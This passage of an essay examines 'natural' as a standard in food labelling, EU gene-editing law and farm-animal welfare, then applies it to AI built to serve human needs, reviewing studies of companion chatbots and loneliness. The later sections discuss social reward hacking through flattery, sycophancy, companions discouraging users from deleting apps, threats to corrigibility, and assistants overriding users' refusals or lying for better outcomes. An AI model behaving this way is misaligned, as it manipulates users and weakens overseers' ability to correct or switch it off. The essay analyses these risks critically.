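Feser's argument against contraception fits under natural purpose, and caution about a pill that replaces sleep fits under the wisdom of nature. The Council did not judge which account is right. It concluded that people use the words as "placeholders" for different values, and so talk past one another. One person quoted in a newspaper trusted stem cells because, unlike Botox, they were not man-made. Botox comes from a bacterium, but her worry was about safety. Safety tests could reassure her, but not the speaker in Parliament who called hybrid embryos unnatural out of concern for human dignity.

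The Nuffield Council on Bioethics therefore advised policy-makers not to use these words without explaining the values behind them. Lawmakers who put "natural" into a rule also have to give it a test that officials can apply.

### Food labels

The United States has no formal definition of "natural" for most food. Fortune (2015) reports that the Federal Trade Commission tried to define it in the mid-1970s as "no artificial ingredients and only minimal processing", but found the definition too unwieldy and gave up in 1983. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also tried to define the term in 1991, without success.

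The FDA relies on an informal policy for the word "natural", which it describes in *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling*. A food is natural if it contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect to find in it. All added colours count against it, whatever their source. After some courts asked whether food with genetically engineered ingredients or high-fructose corn syrup could be natural, the FDA invited the public to comment on how to define the word. It stopped taking comments in May 2016 and still has no formal definition.

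This test compares what companies add to a food with what shoppers expect. It does not cover pesticides or explicitly address pasteurisation or irradiation. The FDA also did not consider whether "natural" should imply any benefit to health. Sweets made from cane sugar and fruit juice could probably pass, and they would harm the man with a ruinous taste for sugar as much as any other sweets. If most makers of a food start using the same synthetic thickener, shoppers may come to expect it, and the policy's wording would then seem to allow it.

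The Department of Agriculture has a different test for meat and poultry. Its 1982 guidance, reproduced in the Natural Products Association's *Notification of Request for Comments*, requires that the product have no artificial ingredients and be no more than minimally processed. A sausage can therefore lose the "natural" label because of heavy processing that might not disqualify a breakfast cereal.

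In February 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to a related claim, "no artificial colors". According to Skadden's *FDA's New Enforcement Discretion on 'No Artificial Colors' Claims* (2026), companies could previously make this claim only if they had added no colour at all. Now they need only avoid certified synthetic colours, which come from petroleum. A company can therefore say that a lemonade tinted with beetroot juice has no artificial colours, though under the FDA's older policy on "natural" it still could not call the drink natural. NutraIngredients' *FDA eases 'no artificial colors' labeling rules* (2026) quotes Sarah Sorscher of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, who criticised the change because additives outside the certified group, such as titanium dioxide, are also associated with health risks. Shoppers who avoid artificial colours for their health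 can't learn from either rule which colours are harmful.

### Gene-edited crops

In the European Union, whether a company may sell a plant depends partly on naturalness. A 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism, or GMO, as one whose genetic material has changed in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Companies need authorisation to sell GMOs and must label them. The directive exempts some older techniques, including one in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Irradiating seeds is not natural, but breeders had done it for decades and the results had a good safety record.

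Gene editing later allowed breeders to change chosen letters of a plant's DNA. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the directive. A plant with one edited letter therefore needed authorisation, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not. The rule was also hard to enforce because laboratories cannot tell whether identical DNA came from nature, conventional breeding or editing, as the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) states. Because the old test depended on a plant's history, two plants with the same DNA could have different legal status.

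The new regulation looks mainly at the finished plant. It exempts "category 1" plants, those that "could also occur naturally" or come from conventional breeding, from the law on GMOs. An edited plant qualifies if it stays within these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion is at most 20 DNA letters long. Deletions can be any length.
- No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has more than three such changes.
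- There are at most 20 changes for each copy of the genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so it could have 120.

Longer insertions can also qualify if the sequence already exists in plants that breeders could cross with the crop, usually provided the insertion does not interrupt a gene. The European Commission says that the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules remain until then.

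These limits are far more definite than the FDA's policy, and two competent officials should nearly always agree on whether a plant meets them. But they measure resemblance to ordinary plants, not safety. A newly designed insertion of 21 letters puts a plant in the stricter category even if it has no effect, while deleting an entire gene doesn't necessarily do so. Under the regulation, checking a plant's category involves no risk assessment. Its drafters reasoned that category 1 plants carry risks comparable to those of conventional ones. That is a good argument for treating the two alike, but it doesn't show that either is safe. For example, around 1970, American breeders had to withdraw the Lenape potato, a product of ordinary crossing, because it contained too much of a natural poison.

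The lawmakers evidently saw this problem, because they added exceptions based on harm. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide go into the stricter category no matter how small the edit is, since farmers might use more herbicide and the insecticide might kill pollinators. Food from a category 1 plant also needs a risk assessment if its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances has changed significantly. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants until the EU has considered the matter further, although the law treats these plants as natural for most other purposes.

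Opponents have different complaints. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) quotes Safe Food Advocacy Europe, which objects to "invisible and undetectable" plants without labels or traceability. This is a little overstated, because seeds will be labelled and a public database will list the plants, but the food itself will not carry a label for shoppers. Other groups fear that patents will strengthen large seed companies. A company can patent an edited plant even if the same change could have occurred naturally, so proving that it could does not address this fear. The Nuffield Council's advice would have been useful here, because a dispute about corporate power needs rules about patents.

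### From the Brambell report to hen law

Unlike these two laws, farm-animal law requires people to provide what another creature needs. A farmer controls nearly everything in a hen's life and has a legal duty to meet some of her natural needs, including needs to behave in certain ways. This makes farm-animal law the closest precedent for asking AI to provide for humans' natural needs and behaviours.

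The duty grew out of a public scandal. In 1964 the campaigner Ruth Harrison described British factory farming in her book *Animal Machines*, and the government set up a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell to investigate. The committee reported in 1965 that an animal should at least have room to stand up, lie down, turn round, groom itself and stretch its limbs. In an appendix, the ethologist W. H. Thorpe argued that innate dispositions determine a very large part of animal behaviour, and that suppressing them can cause intense, prolonged emotional disturbance.

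In 1979 Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council developed these ideas into the Five Freedoms, which were freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from injury and disease, and from fear or stress, and freedom to perform most normal patterns of behaviour. Dawkins (2023), in *Farm animal welfare*, explains that the Council chose "normal" over "natural" because domesticated animals may behave differently from their wild ancestors. Governments and food companies around the world adopted the Five Freedoms. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires anyone responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including its need to behave normally and any need to live with or apart from other animals, which matters for animals such as hamsters that fight when they share a cage.

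The European Union's 1999 directive on laying hens turned the general idea into measurements. From 2012 it banned barren battery cages, in which each hen had 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and no nest or perch. Farmers could still use cages if each hen had at least 750 square centimetres, access to a nest, 15 centimetres of perch, and litter to peck and scratch in.

An advantage of these requirements is that an inspector can check them with a tape measure, but the inspector learns only what the farmer has provided, not how the hens are. The directive also covers only some of hens' natural behaviours. It provides for nesting, perching and scratching, but hens also run, flap their wings and fly short distances, and a cage with slightly more than an A4 sheet of space per bird leaves little room for that. Anyone who protects some natural behaviours and not others has to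 answer Mill's question about how they chose. Animal welfare scientists have found a way to test which behaviours matter to the animals.

### What animals will pay for access

Their method comes from economics. Researchers put something behind a door, make the door harder to open, and record how much effort an animal will make to get through. In the newest of these studies of hens, Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*, used two of the common measures. The reservation price is the heaviest door that the animal will push. The elasticity of demand is roughly

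elasticity = −(percentage change in visits) ÷ (percentage change in door weight).

If a door becomes 10% heavier and an animal's visits fall by 2%, the elasticity is 0.2. If visits fall by 15%, it is 1.5. A value below 1 means that visits fall by a smaller percentage than the door's weight rises, much as people keep buying bread when it gets more expensive.

The best-known experiment of this kind concerned mink on fur farms. Wild mink patrol territories kilometres long and dive for prey, while farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Fur farmers argued that their mink must have adapted, because they were healthy and bred well. In *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a draft of their 2001 *Nature* paper, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough describe giving each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary cage connected to seven compartments. One had a pool 20 centimetres deep. Five others had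 a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or new objects every day, including traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. The doors had weights of up to 1.25 kilograms.

Although farmers had bred these mink in captivity for over seventy generations, the animals still put the most effort into reaching the swimming pool, pushed the heaviest doors for it, and cut their visits to it least as the doors got heavier. The researchers then blocked access to some of the resources for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. It rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and by about 34% when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment.

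The evidence from cortisol is weaker than the evidence from the doors. Cortisol also helps fuel activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool were those whose activity increased most. These mink had been using the pool for weeks, so the experiment shows the effect of losing it. A mink that has never swum may not miss swimming in the same way, although it could still be worse off without it.

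Hens will work for each of the three things that the 1999 directive added to cages. In *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens*, Olsson and Keeling (2002) found the heaviest door that each of seven hungry hens would push to reach food. At dusk, they then offered each hen either a perch or an unusable sham perch. Six hens pushed through a weighted door for the real perch, and only one did for the sham. The median hen pushed a door 75% as heavy as the heaviest she had pushed for food. In the wild, perching protects hens from predators and helps them keep warm. Hens in a shed have no predators to escape, but they still want to perch even though perching has lost most of its original use.

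How much a hen values a nest depends on how soon she will lay. In *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, Cooper and Appleby (2003) trained 12 hens to push a locked door to reach a nest box, and also to return to a home pen with food, water, litter and a perch. Forty minutes before laying, a hen worked about as hard to reach the nest as she did to return to her home pen after four hours without food. Twenty minutes before laying, she worked even harder for the nest. A farmer who tested her at another time of day could easily conclude that she didn't need one.

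The evidence on litter is less clear. Matthews, Temple and Foster (1994), in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions*, found that hens worked as readily for peat as for food. But LayWel, a European research project on hen housing, reported no consensus about which kind of litter hens prefer, so their need for litter is better established than which kind meets it.

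Food is a convenient yardstick for how much an animal wants other things, but its value depends on how hungry the animal is. Cartoni Mancinelli and her colleagues tested nine hens and found that some pushed a 750-gram door to go outdoors, while none pushed a 650-gram door for feed. This is weak evidence that hens value going outdoors above eating. The average reservation price was the same for both, and every evening the hens got 90 grams of feed without pushing a door, enough to keep them healthy. The outdoor test also came second, when the hens had more practice with heavy doors. Still, it is fair to conclude that hens want to go outside quite badly.

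### Dawkins's alternative

Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford biologist who pioneered these experiments, thinks they show that natural behaviour is the wrong standard. Running from a predator is natural, but animals avoid having to do it if they can. A wild animal may be hiding because it is afraid, or searching for food because it is starving. Its behaviour is then a sign that something is wrong and the animal is trying to fix it. Many wild animals also die young from disease, hunger or cold, and Dawkins notes that many natural environments would fail the Five Freedoms.

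She also disputes Thorpe's picture of instinct. In her view, natural selection has mostly shaped what animals find rewarding and left them flexible about how to get it. Cows naturally rub against trees and fences. On some farms they have learned to press a button that starts a rotating brush, and they stand still while it grooms them. They will push open very heavy gates to reach the brush and choose it over a tree, so a farmer who insisted on natural behaviour would be giving them the option they like less.

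Dawkins proposes to judge welfare by whether animals are healthy and have what they want. Knowledge of natural behaviour is still useful for guessing what they want, but each guess needs a test. If a company advertises that its chickens have blocks to peck, it should show that they peck the blocks and will work to reach them. What animals want also differs within a species. Adult laying hens choose high perches at night, heavy young meat chickens prefer low platforms, and small chicks sleep on the ground under their mother. An inspector who scored all of them on perching would misjudge two of the three groups. John Webster, one of the originators of the Five Freedoms, later decided that the most important one should have been the "Freedom to choose".

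This is a better standard than natural behaviour, and the mink show that it can be just as demanding. Faunalytics' *Beyond Natural Behavior In Animal Welfare Science* summarises another of Dawkins's arguments, that domesticated animals may no longer want what their ancestors wanted. It took an experiment to find out that the mink did want the pool.

Her standard also has difficulties. Its two parts can conflict, as she accepts, because animals do not always choose what is good for their health. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that the parent birds would eat until they became ill, so farmers ration their feed, which leaves them hungry. These birds are in much the same position as the man with the sweets. Dawkins gives no formula for weighing their hunger against their health, but calls for research on farms to find the best balance. Breeders could also meet her standard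 by changing what hens want, producing birds that do not care about nests.

Philosophers have questioned her decision to leave consciousness out of the definition. Birch (2022), in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, argues that a definition that doesn't mention feelings makes measures of welfare easier to validate, but one that includes them better explains why welfare matters. For example, scientists can measure how strongly a mink is motivated to swim by how heavy a door it will push to reach water, but most people who object to fur farms also believe that being unable to swim feels bad to the mink.

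### Where the comparison with people fails

The history of farm-animal welfare suggests that a standard of natural behaviour works best as a source of guesses about what individuals need, which someone then has to check against those individuals. Such guesses can be checked much better for humans than for farm animals.

Measuring how hard someone will work for something doesn't separate a need from a craving. A smoker will pay a great deal for cigarettes, and a lonely user might work very hard to reach his chatbot. Taking the thing away and measuring stress doesn't separate them either, because a smoker without cigarettes is also under stress. But a smoker can say that he wishes he didn't want to smoke, explain what he gets from smoking, and perhaps suggest a substitute. A hen can only show how much she wants something, so researchers have to run another experiment to learn whether she values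 a nest for its shape or its privacy.

An animal in an experiment can also choose only among the options people give it. No experimenter offers a hen the option of leaving the farm, and the 1999 directive assumes that people will sell her eggs and eventually kill her. The law makes her captivity less bad, whether or not she accepts it. An adult human can refuse the whole arrangement, even one that meets every need on the list. The woman who is content alone can tell an assistant to stop suggesting company, and it should stop, but a hen has no way to give a farmer such an instruction.

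People can also change the standard that others apply to them. Gay activists confronted the psychiatrists who had classified them as ill, presented evidence and helped to get the diagnosis removed. Hens, by contrast, depended on campaigners and scientists to get the barren cage replaced. A system that inferred people's needs only by watching them, as researchers watch mink, would give them no way to make that kind of correction.

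What people say is not always reliable, since they may be frightened, misinformed or used to having very little, so it is still worth watching what they do. Some people, such as infants and Sesha, cannot say what they enjoy, so their carers have to learn it largely from how they respond. Carers can do this without treating them as farmers treat hens, because the law gives them rights that no farm animal has and their families can object on their behalf.

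## AI designed to serve needs rather than preferences

AI developers have mostly trained their systems on what people say they want. Some researchers think developers should aim for needs, flourishing or competence instead, but few of them derive these goals from human nature. The best evidence so far concerns the need for company.

### Proposals for a different target

Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that people who promote AI often say it should serve human needs without saying what a need is. They warned that the word is powerful, because "I need coffee" implies that tea won't do, and whoever decides what people need influences who gets resources. An AI system that determined a patient's needs would have much more power than one that only listed treatments. They preferred to define needs as gaps between what people, organisations or societies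 have achieved and what they desire to achieve. This makes needs measurable in principle, but the ends come from desires rather than human nature, so Barry could still say that only the ends matter. Watkins and Human offered no measure and mostly asked researchers in different fields to work one out.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that an AI system can change the preferences people use to judge it. They expect this to get worse as systems remember their users and act for them, because people will feel they have a relationship with the system. "Socioaffective alignment" means judging a system partly by how it affects a user's psychology and relationships over time. Their standard is the three needs of self-determination theory: competence, autonomy and relatedness.

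This proposal relies on human nature more than the others do. It describes humans as social animals whose brains respond to being liked much as they respond to material rewards. But that response also makes people easy to exploit, so it can't show whether a companion that triggers it is good for its user. Kirk and colleagues leave measurement to future studies of real users. They also don't say how to weigh one need against another, or present comfort against later growth.

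*Positive Alignment* has the broadest target, flourishing, which it takes to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper combines four kinds of theory, in which a good life consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, of certain objective goods, or of exercising characteristic human capacities well. Only the last is plainly about human nature. The paper does not choose between them because these elements of a good life often support one another. But they conflict for the man with the sweets, who gets pleasure and what he wants but harms his health. The paper's answer to such conflicts is that users should choose their own targets, which brings it close to informed preference.

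Existing tests of flourishing mostly grade single answers, so *Positive Alignment* calls for studies that follow users over a long time. Until these exist, it suggests quicker signs, such as whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected. A better sign is whether an assistant that helps with a task also leaves the user more able to do it alone, because that is harder to fake than a feeling.

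In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan treat evolved values as a danger, arguing that evolution and early culture shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal loyalty, which are a poor basis for running large societies. Dearnaley would include many of the same values in the target. Kazeev and Phan want each part of their own target to be checked against something other than approval. Designers would check forecasts against events, medical advice against patients' health, and, to test honesty, a system's stated confidence against its internal estimates. Their proposal is more definite than the others, but the user's goal determines which outcome counts, so a competent, honest and lawful assistant could help the man find the cheapest sweets in the city.

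### What developers have published

Developers' own rules are more modest. OpenAI has amended its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to explicitly include supporting and respecting users' real-world relationships. It has also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. Its principles for users under 18 include encouraging offline relationships. Anthropic wants its model Claude to direct people who mention suicidal thoughts toward helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. The company also reports working to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

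The rule about real-world relationships gives little guidance on lonely users, who may have few such relationships to support. OpenAI says that the Model Spec changes as it learns about "user preferences and needs", but that phrase leaves open which should take priority when they conflict.

### The artificial companion

A chatbot that acts as a friend might meet a lonely man's need for company. It might instead make him feel better without meeting that need, or weaken the desire that would have led him to look for people. These outcomes are easy to confuse because he might be cheerful in all three cases.

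There is fairly good evidence that chatbots improve people's mood for a while. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's study of 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed as a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but talking to Sam didn't reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

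Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Grisez would have expected this, since on his account friends care about each other's good. But the study didn't test that explanation separately, and the result might also reflect the possibility of meeting a fellow student in person.

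In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

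*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points keener to have AI companionship in future.

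The warm versions slightly improved people's mood on the day but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit was probably small. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the result only compares warm chatbots with cold ones and doesn't show how either kind affects someone who would otherwise talk to nobody.

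Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, the share of people showing both would be

0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28,

which is more than the trial found. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. The pattern was more common with warm versions than with cold ones, by about one person in 23.

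The need for relatedness could be a need to feel connected, which these chatbots did little to meet, or a need for friends who care about each other, which they couldn't have met. The two views lead to mostly the same conclusion about the present results, but they would lead to different conclusions about a future companion that kept people from feeling lonely for years. The participants were mostly students or members of the general public, and Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, thinks companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

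### Whether chatbots weaken the wish for company

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closest to measuring the motive to seek out other people. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand the problem. They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about it enough.

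In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. But both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the wish for company weakens before behaviour changes, or whether the effect is too small ever to change behaviour.

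In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, roughly half for 14 days and the rest for one day. Relative to the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

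Most of these people had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not companionship. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Asking for help is one way people keep in touch, so an assistant may reduce their contact with others just by answering questions well. But the effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this difference.

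Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the worry about the lonely user, but the same pattern would appear if people with little company turned to chatbots. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. They also cite studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness.

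The chatbot will probably cheer the lonely man up a little without doing much for his loneliness. An assistant has no good reason to deny him that comfort, but it would be wrong to record his need for company as met.

### Failures of a powerful provider

A designer might score loneliness as

loneliness = contact wanted − contact had.

Suppose a lonely man wants ten conversations a week and has four. A system that tries to reduce his loneliness score can help him find six more or persuade him that four are plenty. Persuading him may be easier, and the score would be the same either way. Counting only his actual conversations would prevent this, but then the system could fill his week with conversations with people he dislikes.

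In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues describe a related failure, "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Designers can replace ratings with a measure of need, but a capable system may exploit that measure too.

Needs are meant to be a safer standard for AI than preferences because nobody can talk a person out of them. This is true of the need for water but much less clearly true of the need for company. A powerful system might change the need itself, perhaps with a drug or by bringing up children who never come to want other people. If those children really did well alone, they would not need company, and a theory of need would give no grounds for objecting. Any objection would have to rest on something else, such as the value of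 friendship or the fact that the children had no say.

A provider can also create the needs it meets. Kirk and colleagues mention a standard example from AI safety, a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean. An AI companion that is rewarded for each evening of comfort has a similar incentive to make its user miserable without it. Replika chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app, and users have grieved when companion services shut down. This threatens corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify an AI system or switch it off without resistance. Even if the system doesn't resist, its users may resist for it, and its maker can cite their grief as evidence that they need it.

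Designers could test whether an AI system meets a need by withdrawing it for a while, as researchers did with the mink's pool. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood when people lost their AI assistants, and loneliness fell, so those assistants probably weren't meeting a social need. Distress would have been harder to interpret, because it can be a sign of dependence rather than need, as it is when smokers go without cigarettes.

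Designing AI to serve needs also gives a provider an excuse to ignore refusals, since people can need what they don't want. If a woman who is content alone tells her assistant to stop suggesting company, an assistant that manages her calendar and is designed to meet a human need for company has a reason to invite a visitor anyway. She can avoid a pushy friend more easily than an assistant that runs her home. If the assistant's theory of human needs is wrong about her, it will make the same mistake with everyone like her.

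### Paternalism

Overriding the woman's refusal seems wrong even if the theory is right and she would be better off with visitors. Adults are entitled to make some bad decisions about their own lives, and a system that gives them what they need instead of what they ask for treats them like children.

*Positive Alignment* gives the best reply by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". People go to doctors and lawyers because they want better judgement than their own, but they keep the final decision. Similarly, one user could ask for an assistant that challenges her and another for one that just follows instructions. Alice chose guidance when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food.

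The case for serving needs is stronger because following preferences isn't neutral either. Somebody has to choose how an assistant behaves before its user has expressed any considered view, and a flattering default influences people too. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company judging by the first impressions recorded in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial would have chosen a warm version, though most of that version's advantage soon disappeared.

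Consent leaves some questions open about when an AI should put a person's needs before her preferences. Suppose Alice tells her assistant on Monday to refuse her junk food, then wants some on Tuesday. A sensible rule might make her wait a day before cancelling the arrangement, so that she can change her mind without a passing craving ending it. Her consent means little if the assistant talked her into giving it. Sesha can't give this kind of consent, so somebody has to judge what is good for her. A government system that divides a health budget can't set a different budget for each citizen.

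In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan also limit how a system may help. A system graded only on results would learn that some lies work, because patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick with it. They therefore make honesty a constraint that the system may not trade for better results. It can choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, as an honest doctor does, but it can't invent good news. Honesty also protects consent, since people can't meaningfully agree to guidance from a system that lies to them about what it is doing.

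### Four roles for nature in a specification

A designer who wants to use facts about human nature doesn't have to make them the whole target. They could have any of four roles, and some demand much less of the theory behind them than others:

| Role | What the system does for the lonely man | What the theory has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the objective | Tries to give him the company that humans need | A complete account of what to provide, why, and how to handle conflicts and exceptions |
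| Setting a minimum | Makes sure he always has some way to reach other people | A short list of things that nearly everyone is badly off without, and a threshold for each |
| Serving as evidence about unstated wants | Guesses that he would like to meet people, then asks him | Generalisations that predict what people want better than chance |
| Prompting caution before irreversible change | Requires strong evidence before permanently removing his desire for company | A reason to expect hidden costs when somebody alters a long-standing human trait |

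Defining the objective is the most demanding role for a theory because it has to cover every case the system will encounter. It has to determine whether the lonely man's comfort tonight matters more than his friendships next year, and whether his need comes before somebody else's. *Positive Alignment* attempts something this broad but leaves much of the choice to users.

Setting a minimum requires a less complete theory, because people who disagree about the best life can still agree that hunger and solitary confinement are bad. The designer has to add the value premise that nobody should fall below the minimum, and decide what to do when resources are too scarce to keep everyone above it. For competent adults, the minimum should usually be an offer, so that the contented woman can decline it. The floor in *Position* is different because it limits how the AI behaves rather than guaranteeing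 people anything in particular.

Human nature doesn't need any moral authority if an AI system uses it only as evidence of what a person wants, because the person's own wishes are the reason to help. A theory of human nature can even be wrong about why people want something, as long as it correctly predicts that they do. But it has to predict what people actually choose and enjoy, which questionnaires about ideal partners did rather badly. Once the person says what they want, the system should follow that answer over its guess.

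Caution doesn't depend on the idea that natural things are good either. Suppose a treatment would permanently remove the man's desire for company. It has a 99% chance of improving his life by 10 units and a 1% chance of a hidden cost of 2,000. Its expected value is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1.

If he could reverse the treatment as soon as the problem appeared, and so limit the cost to 20 units, the expected value would be

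0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.

The decision here depends on whether the treatment can be undone, and the same would be true of a treatment that removed an acquired ability such as reading. Evolutionary history can only help estimate the chance of a hidden harm. Bostrom and Sandberg's question about why humans didn't already evolve a proposed improvement helps with that estimate. The designer also has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting, because a patient who dies while researchers run another trial can't take the treatment later.
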